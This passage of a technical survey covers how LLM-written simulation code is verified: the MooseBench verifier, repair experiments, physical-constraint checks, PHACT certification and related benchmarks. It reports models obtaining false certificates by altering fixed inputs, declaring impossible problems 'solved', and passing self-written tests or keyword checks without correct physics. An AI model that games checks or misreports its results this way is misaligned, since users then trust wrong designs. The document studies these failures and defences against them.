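Missing objects are just as easy to overlook. MOOSE treats an edge without a boundary condition as insulated, so if an input file omits the cooling of a hot wall, the simulated wall loses no heat and MOOSE gives no error message.

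### How the verifier reads a file

Because every object has a fixed meaning, a program can work backwards from the file to the equation. The verifier by Song and colleagues does this in four steps, without a solver and without a language model as judge:

1. It looks up each object in a table that gives the term added by each of 130 kernel types, with similar tables for boundary and initial conditions. If a coefficient is defined elsewhere in the file, the verifier follows the name to the number.
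2. It puts the result into a standard form. Two diffusion kernels with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06 become one with 0.1, a condition on a list of edges becomes one condition per edge, and an explicit inflow of zero disappears because it adds nothing.
3. It matches the names of the variables. If the file has a single variable `u` and the specification a single variable `c`, they must be the same quantity. With several variables, the verifier compares the kinds of terms in their equations, and if two equations look alike it doesn't guess.
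4. It pairs the terms and conditions in the file with those in the specification and compares their contents. Numbers have to agree to one part in a million.

The verifier marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item is violated if it differs from the specification, is missing from the file, or is in the file but not in the specification. It is unresolved if the verifier can't decide, for example because the file uses an object that is not in the table or calculates a coefficient from a formula. A file passes only if every item is satisfied.

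A report on a file by GPT-5.4 lists two violations. The coefficient for heat diffusion is 1 instead of 30, and a source of a dissolved substance doesn't depend on the temperature, though it should. The report leaves four more items unresolved. Three of them belong to a cooling condition whose object type is missing from the table, so the cooling may well be correct.

To test the verifier, Song and colleagues altered files written by experts. They made 962 changes that preserve the physics, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two. The verifier accepted all of them, while a simpler program that compared the files object by object flagged 742. The team also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 (98%) and left nine unresolved,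 and the other 18 were deletions that left no equation to reconstruct.

Song and colleagues built the verifier to recognise exactly the kinds of harmless change used in the test, so its perfect score on them is less impressive than it looks. A language model may rewrite an equation in a way they did not foresee. The harmful changes were also single, clean edits to correct files, while a file written by a language model can contain several errors and unfamiliar objects at once.

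### How many runnable files were wrong

MooseBench has 220 requests that describe the physics without MOOSE's vocabulary. Almost half concern heat conduction, and the others cover flow through porous rock or soil, elastic and plastic deformation, and the growth of material phases. The researchers wrote a reference file for each request, and the verifier derived the specification from that file.

In May 2026, the researchers gave three language models only the requests. In November, for a revised version of the study, they tested newer models and had each one first write down the specification it took from the request.

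| Language model | Given or wrote first | Runnable, of 220 | With a violation | Only unresolved items | Fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request only | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | request only | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | request only | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | own specification | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | own specification | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
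| GPT-6 Luna | own specification | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | own specification | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | own specification | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

GPT-6 Sol wrote almost as many runnable files as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a much larger share of them was wrong. Someone who ranked the language models by runnable files would put GPT-6 Sol ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra, which produced twice as many fully satisfied ones. Even GPT-6.1 Terra achieved full satisfaction on only 34% of the requests. (Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, rarely produced a runnable file at all.)

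"Runnable" here includes files that started to compute but failed later. Of the 348 runnable files from the first three rows, 272 ran to the end, and 39 to 56% of those still had a violation, depending on the language model.

Among the 180 runnable files with a violation in those rows, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a wrong set of terms and 24 a wrong initial condition. Some files had more than one of these errors. The instructions required the language models to copy every stated value and never to replace one with 1.0 or another default.

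### Whether the violations change the result

A file can differ from the specification and still give the same answer, as the motor with the wrong inductance does at steady speed. Song and colleagues therefore chose 98 requests before any model had answered them, ran the first three language models' files in MOOSE, and compared the solutions with those from the reference files. They measured error as the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference solution. A perfect solution scores 0, one that is zero everywhere scores 1, and the reference solution with its sign reversed scores 2.

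Of 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 1.93, or about twice the size of the correct solution. Of 48 files that satisfied every check, only 6 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 0.000037.

Two violating files were exceptions and agreed almost exactly with the reference. In one, the language model had rewritten an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem, and the verifier raised a false alarm because it didn't detect the equivalence. In the other, the language model had set the diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. This was a real error, but it had no effect because the concentration was the same everywhere.

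Two of the satisfied files were off by about 100% although their equations were right. In both problems the substance reacted within a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the grid cells were 1 to 5 mm wide. Neither the language model's grid nor the experts' grid was fine enough, so the two solutions disagreed. Finding this error requires numerical verification, because comparing equations can't reveal it.

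These results come from a minority of the 294 files. Only 120 ran to the end and could be compared, and 9 of those had only unresolved items. Most of the other 174 failed, used a different region or time span, or could not be matched to the reference.

### Repairs that follow a wrong specification

If the verifier can name the wrong items, its report should help a language model to correct them. Song and colleagues tested this with seven language models, each of which extracted a specification from the request, wrote a file and then received one chance to repair it. They compared three kinds of feedback:

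- an instruction to review the file against the request and the extracted specification
- the log from running the file in MOOSE
- the verifier's report, which compared the file with the extracted specification

They scored the results against the experts' specification. The score is the share of satisfied checks, weighted so that a missing time derivative counts more than a wrong coefficient.

| Language model | Score before repair | Change after self-review | Change after run log | Change after verifier's report |
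|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | +0.008 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | +0.017 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.007 | +0.042 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.193 | +0.060 | +0.038 | +0.070 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.236 | +0.052 | +0.062 | +0.076 |

For three of the seven, the most precise feedback made the files worse. Suppose the request gives a diffusivity of 0.1, and the language model writes 0.01 into its specification but 0.1 into the file. The verifier correctly reports that the two disagree. The language model then changes the correct file to match the wrong specification.

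The violation report based on the faulty specification lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the model had removed a reported violation and thereby created new violations of the experts' specification. For GPT-5.4, the same happened in 30 of 54 such cases. When the models reviewed their own work with the same faulty specification in the prompt, this happened in at most two cases per model.

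Checking only whether the files ran would have missed the damage. Repair with the verifier's report left GPT-5.4 with more runnable files than self-review did (143 versus 138) but a lower average score.

To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues took the three language models that the report had harmed and used the experts' specification to correct a third, two thirds and then all of the correctable errors in the extracted specifications. GPT-5.4's score after repair with the report rose from 0.778 to 0.818, 0.843 and finally 0.864, while its score after self-review rose only from 0.815 to 0.826. The other two models showed the same reversal. Both kinds of repair used the same corrected text, but with a correct specification the verifier's report was more useful than the language model's own review.

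The average quality of a language model's specifications didn't predict whether the report would help it. GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate specifications of the seven models but was among those the report harmed most. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers weighted every check equally, the report still did worse than self-review for GPT-5.4 mini and better for GPT-6 Sol, but neither difference remained statistically significant.

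### Getting the specification right

Enforcing a correct specification with a program takes almost no effort, but obtaining one is harder. GPT-5.4 extracted a specification with no correctable errors in only 58 of 220 cases, even though its instructions were to leave unstated values blank and list what was missing.

Some of these errors concern MOOSE's conventions more than the physics. The specification had to use MOOSE's sign convention, in which a positive reaction coefficient means that a substance is consumed. The researchers later found and corrected 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of their own 220 reference files. Until then, the verifier would have flagged a language model's correct sign for any of these terms as an error.

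A specification is easier for a person to check than the code, because it is shorter and can be read without knowing the simulator. For the diffusing substance, an engineer has to confirm one equation, one coefficient, the conditions at four edges, the starting state and the duration. Blanks in the specification are also useful because they show what to ask the user, such as whether the motor's supply holds the voltage or the current constant.

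Another option is to have several language models each extract a specification from the request, then investigate every disagreement. Models that agree may still all be wrong, as Zou and Liu found for statistical effects. The engineer who made the request is a better judge of its intended meaning.

### How far the MooseBench figures carry

The verifier compares files literally, so some of the files it flags may be correct. For example, it flags a file that uses millimetres throughout when the reference uses metres, or one that mirrors the geometry. This happened with the elastic bar, but such cases can't account for most of the violations, because 56 of the 63 violating files in the numerical comparison gave a different solution.

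Song and colleagues stopped checking the initial condition in steady problems after they had looked at violating files with small errors. The decision makes physical sense because the initial condition in a steady problem is only a starting guess for the solver, although in a nonlinear problem the guess can determine which of several solutions the solver finds. If they had kept the check, the share of wrong files from the first three language models would be 48 to 66% instead of 41 to 60%.

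The test conditions are a bigger limitation. The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, so they could not work through the problem before answering. Each language model had one attempt per request, without the manual or example files. An engineer would more likely use an agent that reasons, consults the documentation and runs its code. The figures therefore measure how often a quick first answer is wrong, and the rate for such an agent could be much lower. But they still show that a file running without errors is poor evidence that it simulates the requested problem.

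Whether the method works also depends on the simulator. Song and colleagues expect it to work with FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, whose input shows the equations term by term, but not directly with OpenFOAM, a widely used package for fluid flow. An ordinary Python script for the motor is also hard to check, because a programmer can arrange the same equations in many ways. Modelica is better suited to this check because its models are written as equations.

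### What other benchmarks count as success

Agents that write simulation code often have high reported success rates. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports 97.8% for its own system and cites 100% for OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 in more than 450 simulations. It also cites 71.8% for a third system, which was tested on a broader range of physics. These rates are hard to compare without knowing what counted as a success.

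Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, reviewed ten benchmarks and found only two that compare the numerical results with a reference. In the others, a simulation counts as successful if it runs to the end or a language model approves it. On FoamBench, a set of 110 flow problems for OpenFOAM, a language model's judgement of the runs and a strict comparison of the computed fields differed by about 20 percentage points.

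A benchmark can also check a model against only part of its specification. In *SimuGen*, Ren, Zang and Guo (2025) had language models rebuild nine block diagrams in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a physical model as connected blocks. The best version scored 94.5%, but the score measures only the share of the original blocks and connections that reappear in the copy. Wrong parameter values and additions don't lower it. A diagram of the base motor with an inductance of 5 mH and an extra friction block would score 100%.

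FEABench is stricter, because each of its 15 main problems has one correct number. Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *FEABench*, gave language models a full description of a physical system and had them operate COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial simulation package. In the best version, an agent revised its code over many rounds, and 88% of its commands ran. It produced a relevant number for only two problems, and only one of these was within 10% of the correct value. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C and the agent reported 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature. Mudur and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had not solved the problem. (On the kelvin scale, the same answer would be off by just 0.6%, so a 10% tolerance means little for temperatures.)

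When another agent solved the same problems in Python, it produced a relevant number for 11 of the 15, and 4 of those numbers were within 10%. Getting code to run was no longer the obstacle, but the agent had to write all the equations and the numerical method itself.

FEABench remains hard for newer language models. Shi and Zhang repeated it in mid-2026 with four general coding agents, and the two best, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, solved 5 of the 15 problems. On FoamBench, the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.4% of the problems, even under the strict comparison of fields, when it had to read a relevant OpenFOAM tutorial first. Without tutorials, it solved 80.9%. FoamBench adapts its problems from the official tutorials, so a tutorial can be close to the solution. But in some failures, the agent copied every setting from the tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the request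 implied.

Other benchmarks leave little doubt about what the user wants. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) states the complete equation, region and conditions for 645 problems, and leaves the choice of grid and numerical method to the language model. A program passes if it runs and is accurate and fast enough. The best language model passed 54.1% on a single attempt with the main software library.

*GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) also prescribed the numerical method. It gave coding agents 50 tasks on fluids, solids and granular materials, with up to an hour for each, and set tolerances tight enough to catch a missing term or a flipped sign. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol passed all 50. Sun and colleagues point out that the benchmark tests whether an agent implements a given method faithfully, not whether it would choose the right physical model.

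The contrast with MooseBench suggests that the specification is the harder part but doesn't prove it, because the agents in GPUPhysBench were also stronger, could reason, and could test their code. The MooseBench study provides better evidence where it gradually corrected the specifications and changed nothing else.

A detailed specification does not guarantee a faithful program either. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 language models on 17 demanding structural mechanics tasks, with precise instructions and reasoning switched on. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of single attempts. Claude Opus 5, which could also run and revise its code in a simple agent, had a 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. Someone who asks once and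 uses the answer benefits only from consistency, because a wrong program gives no visible sign of its error.

Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after checking their own work. In 28.5% of them, the tests contained the same error as the program. Kimi K3, for instance, misinterpreted a material parameter and used that misinterpretation in both the code and the expected results, so the tests passed. This is another form of the MooseBench repair problem.

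The researchers then split the work between two language models. The coder wrote the program, and the tester wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not see its source code. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of three correct programs in a row rose to 88.8%, from 68.8% and 79.4% when each model worked alone on a single attempt. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation and from running the code. The tester also worked from a precise task description, which a user's two-sentence request would not provide.

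## Bounds, conservation laws and impossible designs

A script can match its specification exactly and still be useless, because the specification may describe something impossible. If a user requests a motor that takes 24 W from its supply and delivers 25 W at the shaft, a language model can copy both numbers correctly and write a script for a machine that cannot exist. Because every admissible physical model must meet certain constraints, a program can use them to find such errors without knowing which motor the user has in mind.

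### What each constraint rules out

| Constraint | Test for the base motor | An error it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Range or sign | R, L, J and b are positive, and the efficiency lies between 0 and 1 | a friction coefficient of −1e-4 |
| Algebraic identity | the voltage across the winding's resistance equals R i | a resistance that doesn't match the voltage and current listed beside it |
| Conservation of mass or energy | power in equals power out plus dissipation plus the rate of change of stored energy | a torque that takes power from the shaft and delivers it nowhere |
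| Dissipation | resistance and friction never supply power | friction that drives the rotor |

A physical bound is stricter than the plausible ranges used to check recalled values. An unusual motor's friction coefficient may fall outside the usual range, but it cannot be negative.

Conservation of mass gives a simple test. If 2 kg of water flows into a tank each second and 1.5 kg flows out, the mass in the tank has to grow by 0.5 kg per second. If it grows by 0.6 kg per second in a simulation, the simulation contains an error, though the test doesn't locate it.

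The energy test for the motor follows from its two equations. Multiplying the voltage equation by i and the torque equation by w turns every term into a power. When we add the results, the terms with k cancel, provided that both motor constants are equal, and we get the power balance

U i = R i² + b w² + T w + d/dt (½ L i² + ½ J w²),

where T is the load torque. The supply's power heats the winding, overcomes friction, drives the load, or goes into the magnetic field and the spinning rotor. Other systems have different terms but the same structure.

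This test catches one of the errors that dimension checks missed, in the script that subtracts the rotor's kinetic energy as if it were a torque. At its steady speed of 131 rad/s, the simulated motor draws 419 W. The winding turns 304 W of this into heat and friction dissipates 2 W. The remaining 113 W is unaccounted for, so the script fails the test.

A program that checks only whether the power terms add up would miss the reversed friction sign. The script with that error settles at 500 rad/s and −1 A, so the supply power is −24 W, the winding dissipates 1 W as heat, and friction contributes 25 W. The script's own terms balance, since −24 = 1 − 25, but it fails the dissipation rule because friction is driving the rotor.

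An inductance of 5 mH passes all of these tests, as does any other positive value. A motor with that inductance could exist, even if it isn't the user's motor.

### Tolerances and tests that cannot fail

A simulation has rounding errors and finite time steps, so the two sides of the power balance never agree exactly. A program can divide the difference between them by a typical power and reject the script if the result exceeds, say, 0.1%. If a script fails, rerunning it with half the time step helps to find the cause, because the difference shrinks if it came from the time steps but stays if a term is missing.

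Averaging can hide violations. *The Physics Constraint Paradox* (2025) describes a program that generates data on optical gratings at 100 wavelengths per sample. A sample counted as valid if its mean energy error was below 0.0001. The error at one wavelength could therefore be almost 0.01 if the other 99 were exact. The paper notes that the test misses local violations such as negative absorption, so a program should check the largest error as well as the mean.

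Some tests pass even when the physics is wrong. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had GPT-5.2 write scripts that generate data for a short circuit, and compared the output with real measurements. In the generated data, the resistance matched the voltage divided by the current to within 5.31e-17 ohm. In the measured data, the typical difference was 5.78e-3 ohm. The generated values matched because the script had calculated the resistance by dividing the voltage by the current. The paper treats the exact match as a violation of physics, because separate measurements always contain noise. Such a match can help to expose invented data that somebody presents as measured, but it doesn't show whether the voltage and current are right.

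Checking the current against a bound would have been more informative. The language model's own rule limited the current to the supply voltage divided by an internal resistance of 0.5 ohm, which is 5 A at 2.5 V, yet the generated current averaged 50 A. The measured current was 8.5 A, which also exceeds the limit, so the estimated internal resistance was wrong too. The study also tested only one language model, and its main standard of comparison, the researchers' own modification of Ohm's law, fitted even the measured voltages worse than a constant would have.

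Researchers can also build constraints into the generator. *Physics-informed Diffusion Generative Model for Time-Series Data Synthesis in Dynamic Systems* (2026) did this with a diffusion model, a type of AI system that turns random noise into data. Four measures of constraint violation fell by between 29.7% and 70.0%, but violations did not disappear, so the finished data still need a test that can reject them.

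### Proving that no design exists

If one design fails a test, another might pass, so a proof that a request is impossible has to cover every possible design.

Suppose the request calls for a motor that runs at 24 V, 1 A and 500 rad/s with a load torque of 0.05 N m, and leaves R, k and b open. At steady speed the two equations are

24 = R + 500 k

k = 500 b + 0.05.

Multiplying the second equation by 500 and substituting it into the first gives

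R + 250,000 b = −1.

Neither R nor b can be negative, so no motor meets the request. Failed attempts at choosing R, k and b would not have proved this, however many there were. For linear constraints, a solver can look for such proofs automatically by searching for multipliers that make the equations add up to a contradiction, which anyone can then check by hand. Here the multipliers are 1 and 500, the current and the speed, so the proof is the power balance again.

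Structures need more elaborate solvers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set problems about steel beams loaded beyond collapse and turbine disks spun beyond their burst speed. For each beam, one program looked for the pattern of plastic hinges that turns the beam into a moving mechanism. Another used linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the largest load that the beam's strength can balance. In plastic theory, the first method gives an upper bound on the collapse load and the second gives a lower bound, so if the two results agree, they equal the collapse load. In an earlier study with the same types of problem, Yang and Wang accepted a problem only if two methods agreed to one part in a million on every graded answer.

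Such a proof treats the numbers in the request as exact. When the researchers allowed for rounding in the printed values, every beam in the main set that was overloaded by 3% or less could become feasible. Beams overloaded by 10% or more remained impossible at every combination of extreme values they tried.

### PHACT

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, built constraint tests into a design procedure called PHACT, short for Physics-Anchored Certification. The user states a goal, such as an electrical filter with a certain cutoff frequency. A language model proposes a design, and an ordinary program, the engine, calculates its properties from published equations. If the design falls short, the engine returns the violated law and the size of the violation, and the language model tries again. A run is meant to end with one of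 three verdicts:

- **Certified:** the design meets every requirement.
- **Impossible:** several genuinely different designs have failed for the same physical reason.
- **Unknown:** the goal lies outside the engine's equations.

Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible and five impossible goals in each of five fields: drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of black holes or stars, electrical filters, and nanoparticles for drugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid design for 26 of the 50 feasible goals on its own and for 44 with the engine. Of the other six runs with the engine, three stalled without a verdict, two timed out, and one ended with the wrong verdict that the goal was impossible.

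That last run shows that a verdict of "impossible" is weaker here than in the motor example. PHACT infers it from repeated failures, and an untried design might have worked. The verdict is a proof only if the request leaves nothing in the design to vary.

The rise from 26 to 44 also has more than one possible cause, because the engine certified designs, did the calculations and gave the language model further attempts. Successful runs typically needed only one or two calls to the engine.

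The tasks were small, and many can be solved with a single formula. For two of them, the filter and the mass of a pair of stars, a short program without any language model solved all 14 targets the researchers tried. They conclude that the language model's contribution is interpreting requests in ordinary language and working across fields. Both researchers work for Heysuvi Labs, which funded the study and offers a user interface based on PHACT. They also wrote the goals and the engines and classified the goals as feasible or impossible, so an independent set of goals would be a better test.

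### Why the checker must calculate the result itself

One impossible goal concerns two stars or black holes that orbit each other. Their chirp mass is the combination of their masses that governs how quickly the pitch of their gravitational waves rises:

M = (m₁ m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

The request fixes the masses at 36 and 29 times that of the sun and asks for confirmation that the chirp mass is 50. The true value is

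M = 1044^(3/5) / 65^(1/5) = 64.8 / 2.30 = 28.1.

Suppose the checker takes two masses and a chirp mass from the language model and tests whether they agree. The language model can then submit two masses of 57.4, which do give a chirp mass of 50. The checker confirms the calculation even though it is for the wrong pair of stars, because the instruction to keep the masses fixed appears only in the request, which the checker doesn't receive.

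On three goals of this kind, each run five times, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 runs when it always picked the most probable next piece of text. With more random choices, it obtained one in 6 of 15 runs.

The same could happen with the base motor. If a user asks a language model to confirm that the motor reaches 500 rad/s, and the language model is allowed to change the motor constant, it can get that speed by lowering the constant from 0.05 to 0.0458.

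PHACT prevents this by dividing the quantities into three groups. The engine reads the fixed quantities from the request, and the language model cannot overwrite them but may choose the quantities that the request leaves open. The engine then calculates the tested quantity from the other two groups. With the masses fixed at 36 and 29, it gets 28.1 whatever the language model writes.

With this division, Vyas and Stoev observed no false certificates in 80 trials. Fifty trials tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Llama 3.3 70B on all 25 impossible goals each. The other 30 repeated the three goals about stars, 15 with more random choices and 15 with a deliberate fault in the engine. The trials therefore covered at most 28 different goals, too few to establish a low failure rate. The checker's design is better evidence than the count because it leaves the language model no way to enter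 a false result.

However, the guarantee applies only after the fixed values are in the engine. In the experiments, these values came from goals the researchers had prepared. With an ordinary request, someone has to extract the two masses from the text, and a mistake in that step has the same effect as the wrong specifications in MooseBench.

Some systems do the opposite. In *EngiAgent* (2026), the language model that checks the engineering code is told to count relaxing or removing strict constraints as positive when the original problem has proved infeasible. This makes sense if the constraint is a budget that the client might raise. But if it is the power balance, or a mass that the user has fixed, relaxing it solves a different problem.

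### Inability to decline or lack of knowledge

Vyas and Stoev claim that language models design impossible things because "the model is unable to decline", and that more knowledge would not solve the problem. Their results support only part of this. In the main comparison, the language model without the engine was not allowed to decline, and it produced a design that the checker accepted on 7 of the 25 impossible goals. When a new prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", that number fell to 2, though it also refused four feasible goals. But in the main comparison, the language model had also failed on 24 of the 50 feasible goals, where declining would not have helped. Those failures look like gaps in knowledge or calculation.

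Yang and Wang's beam and disk problems distinguish the two explanations more clearly because separate questions ask for the physical limit. Yang and Wang found that Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the limits with typical errors of at most 0.014%. Yet each model rejected at most 2 of the 20 overloaded beams, even though some of the 20 were loaded 30% beyond collapse and the models could have answered "cannot solve".

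These three language models answered an impossible problem in 74 cases. In 27 of them, the model stated the violation, or printed a limit below the given load or speed, and still ended its reply with "solved". In another 29, the answer fitted an altered problem, such as a beam with a stronger section over its middle support. The remaining 18 replies showed no sign that the model had compared the load or speed with the limit.

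The models did much better on a new set of problems, where the researchers asked only whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible beams and disks, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams it received, and neither rejected a feasible one. So these models could recognize and reject impossible designs, but often failed to do so when the request also asked for several numbers. An engineer can therefore ask about feasibility first, in a separate question.

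The wording of the verdict also affects the results. In their earlier study, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" for four language models and asked the models to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Newer language models provide the strongest evidence against the claim that the deficit is built in. Without any engine or warning, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main and most finely graded sets, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 valid ones. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports progress in a related task, writing physics problems. One of its methods often produced parameters outside the physically allowed range, but errors overall fell markedly after the release of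 Gemini 3 Pro.

PHACT's results come from much older language models, so they are weak evidence of how often current ones produce impossible designs. But a perfect score on 70 problems of two types doesn't guarantee reliability either, because a language model that accepts 4% of impossible problems still has about a 6% chance of rejecting 70 in a row. Where the equations are known, an engine takes so little compute that there is hardly a reason not to use one.

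### Building models

In *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models on 128 tasks. In each task, the model had to write simulation code for a building from a description. A program passed the strict test if it ran, gave a natural period of vibration within 30% of a reference value, and reported that the building met the design code. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts passed.

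| Language model | Program ran | Period within 30% | Reported compliance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 7.0% | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 59.1% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.2% | 32.0% | 34.9% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 21.3% | 48.8% | 18.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second at producing code that ran but scored well below the other three models on the strict test. The strict test is still lenient. A building's period is inversely proportional to the square root of its stiffness, so a 30% tolerance on the period accepts anything from 59% to about twice the correct stiffness. The reference periods were themselves estimates from empirical formulas. For compliance, the test searched the output for words such as "pass" or "satisfy", so a program could succeed by printing one of them without checking anything.

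Jiang and colleagues also trained three small language models, rewarding code that ran and periods that were correct. The strict score of one model, Seed-Coder-8B, rose from 0.6% to 75.0%, but its score for the period alone was only 73.8%. A program must have the right period to pass the strict test, so the strict score cannot exceed the period score if both come from the same programs. The other two models' scores contain the same contradiction, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

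A later study, *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), used a physics engine to accept or reject each design. The engine first rejects buildings whose forces don't balance. It then calculates a signed margin for every limit in the building code. For an upper limit, the margin is the limit minus the calculated value, divided by the limit. A design passes only if its smallest margin is at least zero. If the base motor had a peak current of 23 A and a 20 A fuse, the same formula would give a margin of (20 − 23) / 20 = −0.15.

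The language model proposes changes such as an extra wall, and an ordinary program then looks for the thinnest columns that pass. It tries the thickest of 45 column sizes first. If thicker columns never reduce the worst margin, a failure at that size rules out all 45. When the permitted changes run out, the system reports the case as "escalated" instead of returning a faulty design.

To test how much the engine mattered, the researchers replaced it with a language model as judge. The judge accepted 49.4% of the designs, but only 20.6% met the code, so 58.4% of the accepted designs were faulty. With a stronger language model as judge, 56.9% were faulty. The judges saw the design and the limits but no simulation results. The experiment therefore shows that they estimate forces and movements badly without a calculation. They might do much better if they were given the engine's results.

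### Sensing protocols

Experimental plans are harder to test because they state many of their assumptions only in words. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 683 plans for measuring signals from the body, such as muscle activity or blood pressure. Experts labelled 232 as valid, 74 as having a minor issue and 377 as having a fatal flaw.

A program can test for some of the flaws directly. To record a signal with components up to 500 Hz, a device must take more than 1,000 samples per second, so a program can reject a plan that specifies 500 samples per second. Another plan puts a radar sensor behind a 5 mm aluminium plate, which blocks the radar waves. A program can detect this flaw only if somebody has told it that the plate lies between the sensor and the patient.

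The best of six language models scored 53.0 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three labels equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A search for suspicious keywords scored 43.0. The best model missed 20.2% of the fatal flaws, mostly by labelling them minor, while experts found between 92.6% and 100% of each type. In 54% of the misses, the model had overlooked the problem, and in the other 46% it had identified it but understated its severity. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken.

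Liu and colleagues also gave the language models a report from a program that tested some of the constraints. False alarms on valid plans fell from 23.2% to 14.4% on average, but most of the language models also found fewer fatal flaws. GPT-5.5 found 74.8% of them, down from 83.0%. The report covered only constraints a program could calculate, and the language models may have taken the absence of a warning as approval. PHACT, by contrast, is supposed to return "unknown" for a goal outside its engine's equations.

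### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the equations and limits in the engine. Vyas and Stoev note that their engine for drug particles calculates two forces between particles in a liquid, so a certified mixture may still clump in the laboratory if forces from the surrounding water molecules matter. An engine for the base motor, with friction torque b w, would likewise certify a speed for a fan, even though a fan needs b w².

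A proof that a design is impossible also depends on its assumptions. In Yang and Wang's main set, the problem text did not specify which of two steel sections determines the strength over the middle support. The solvers used the weaker one, as standard theory requires. With the stronger one, 14 of the 20 beams classed as impossible could carry their loads.

Searching for designs that pass an engine's tests can also push them towards flaws the engine doesn't test for. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91.3% of the building designs in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison met every limit in the engine. But fewer than half satisfied a rule the engine didn't include, that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. Only 35.6% passed this rule as well as separate earthquake and wind simulations. After the researchers added the rule to the search, the share of designs that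 met the engine's limits fell to 61.5%, but the share that passed everything rose to 45.4%. This figure still depends on the engine's description of the building, because the earthquake and wind simulations use the same physical model.

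## Simulation tests and the language model's own explanations

Even after a physical model has passed every constraint test, the simulation may approximate its equations badly, stop too early, or contain a mistake that no balance check reveals. Engineers therefore run the simulation several times under conditions chosen to expose particular errors. Asking the language model is not a reliable substitute for these runs, because it will readily explain why a result makes sense.

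### Smaller time steps and finer meshes

The simplest way to simulate the base motor is the Euler method. The program calculates how fast the current and the speed are changing, assumes that these rates hold for one time step, and repeats. The peak current at switch-on depends on the length of the step:

| Time step | Peak current | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 48.00 A | 25.03 A |
| 0.5 ms | 24.00 A | 1.03 A |
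| 0.25 ms | 23.34 A | 0.37 A |
| 0.125 ms | 23.14 A | 0.17 A |
| 0.0625 ms | 23.05 A | 0.08 A |

For steps of 0.25 ms and below, halving the step roughly halves the error, as it should with this method. An engineer who doesn't know the exact peak of 22.97 A can use this pattern to estimate the remaining error. The last two peaks differ by 0.09 A, so the last one is probably still about 0.09 A too high. All five runs settle at 461.5 rad/s, so checking the steady speed would not reveal that a step of 1 ms doubles the peak current.

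Refinement cannot expose a wrong parameter, however. With the inductance of 5 mH, the peak converges just as neatly, but to 19.5 A.

Simulations of flow or heat also divide space into a mesh of cells, and the same test applies to cell size. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system in which a language model sets up flow simulations and fixed numerical tests determine whether the system accepts them. One user asked whether the result for a supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. The language model halved the cell size, both runs passed their tests, and the model proposed accepting the result. The system rejected the proposal because nobody had specified how much the result was allowed to change between the two meshes.

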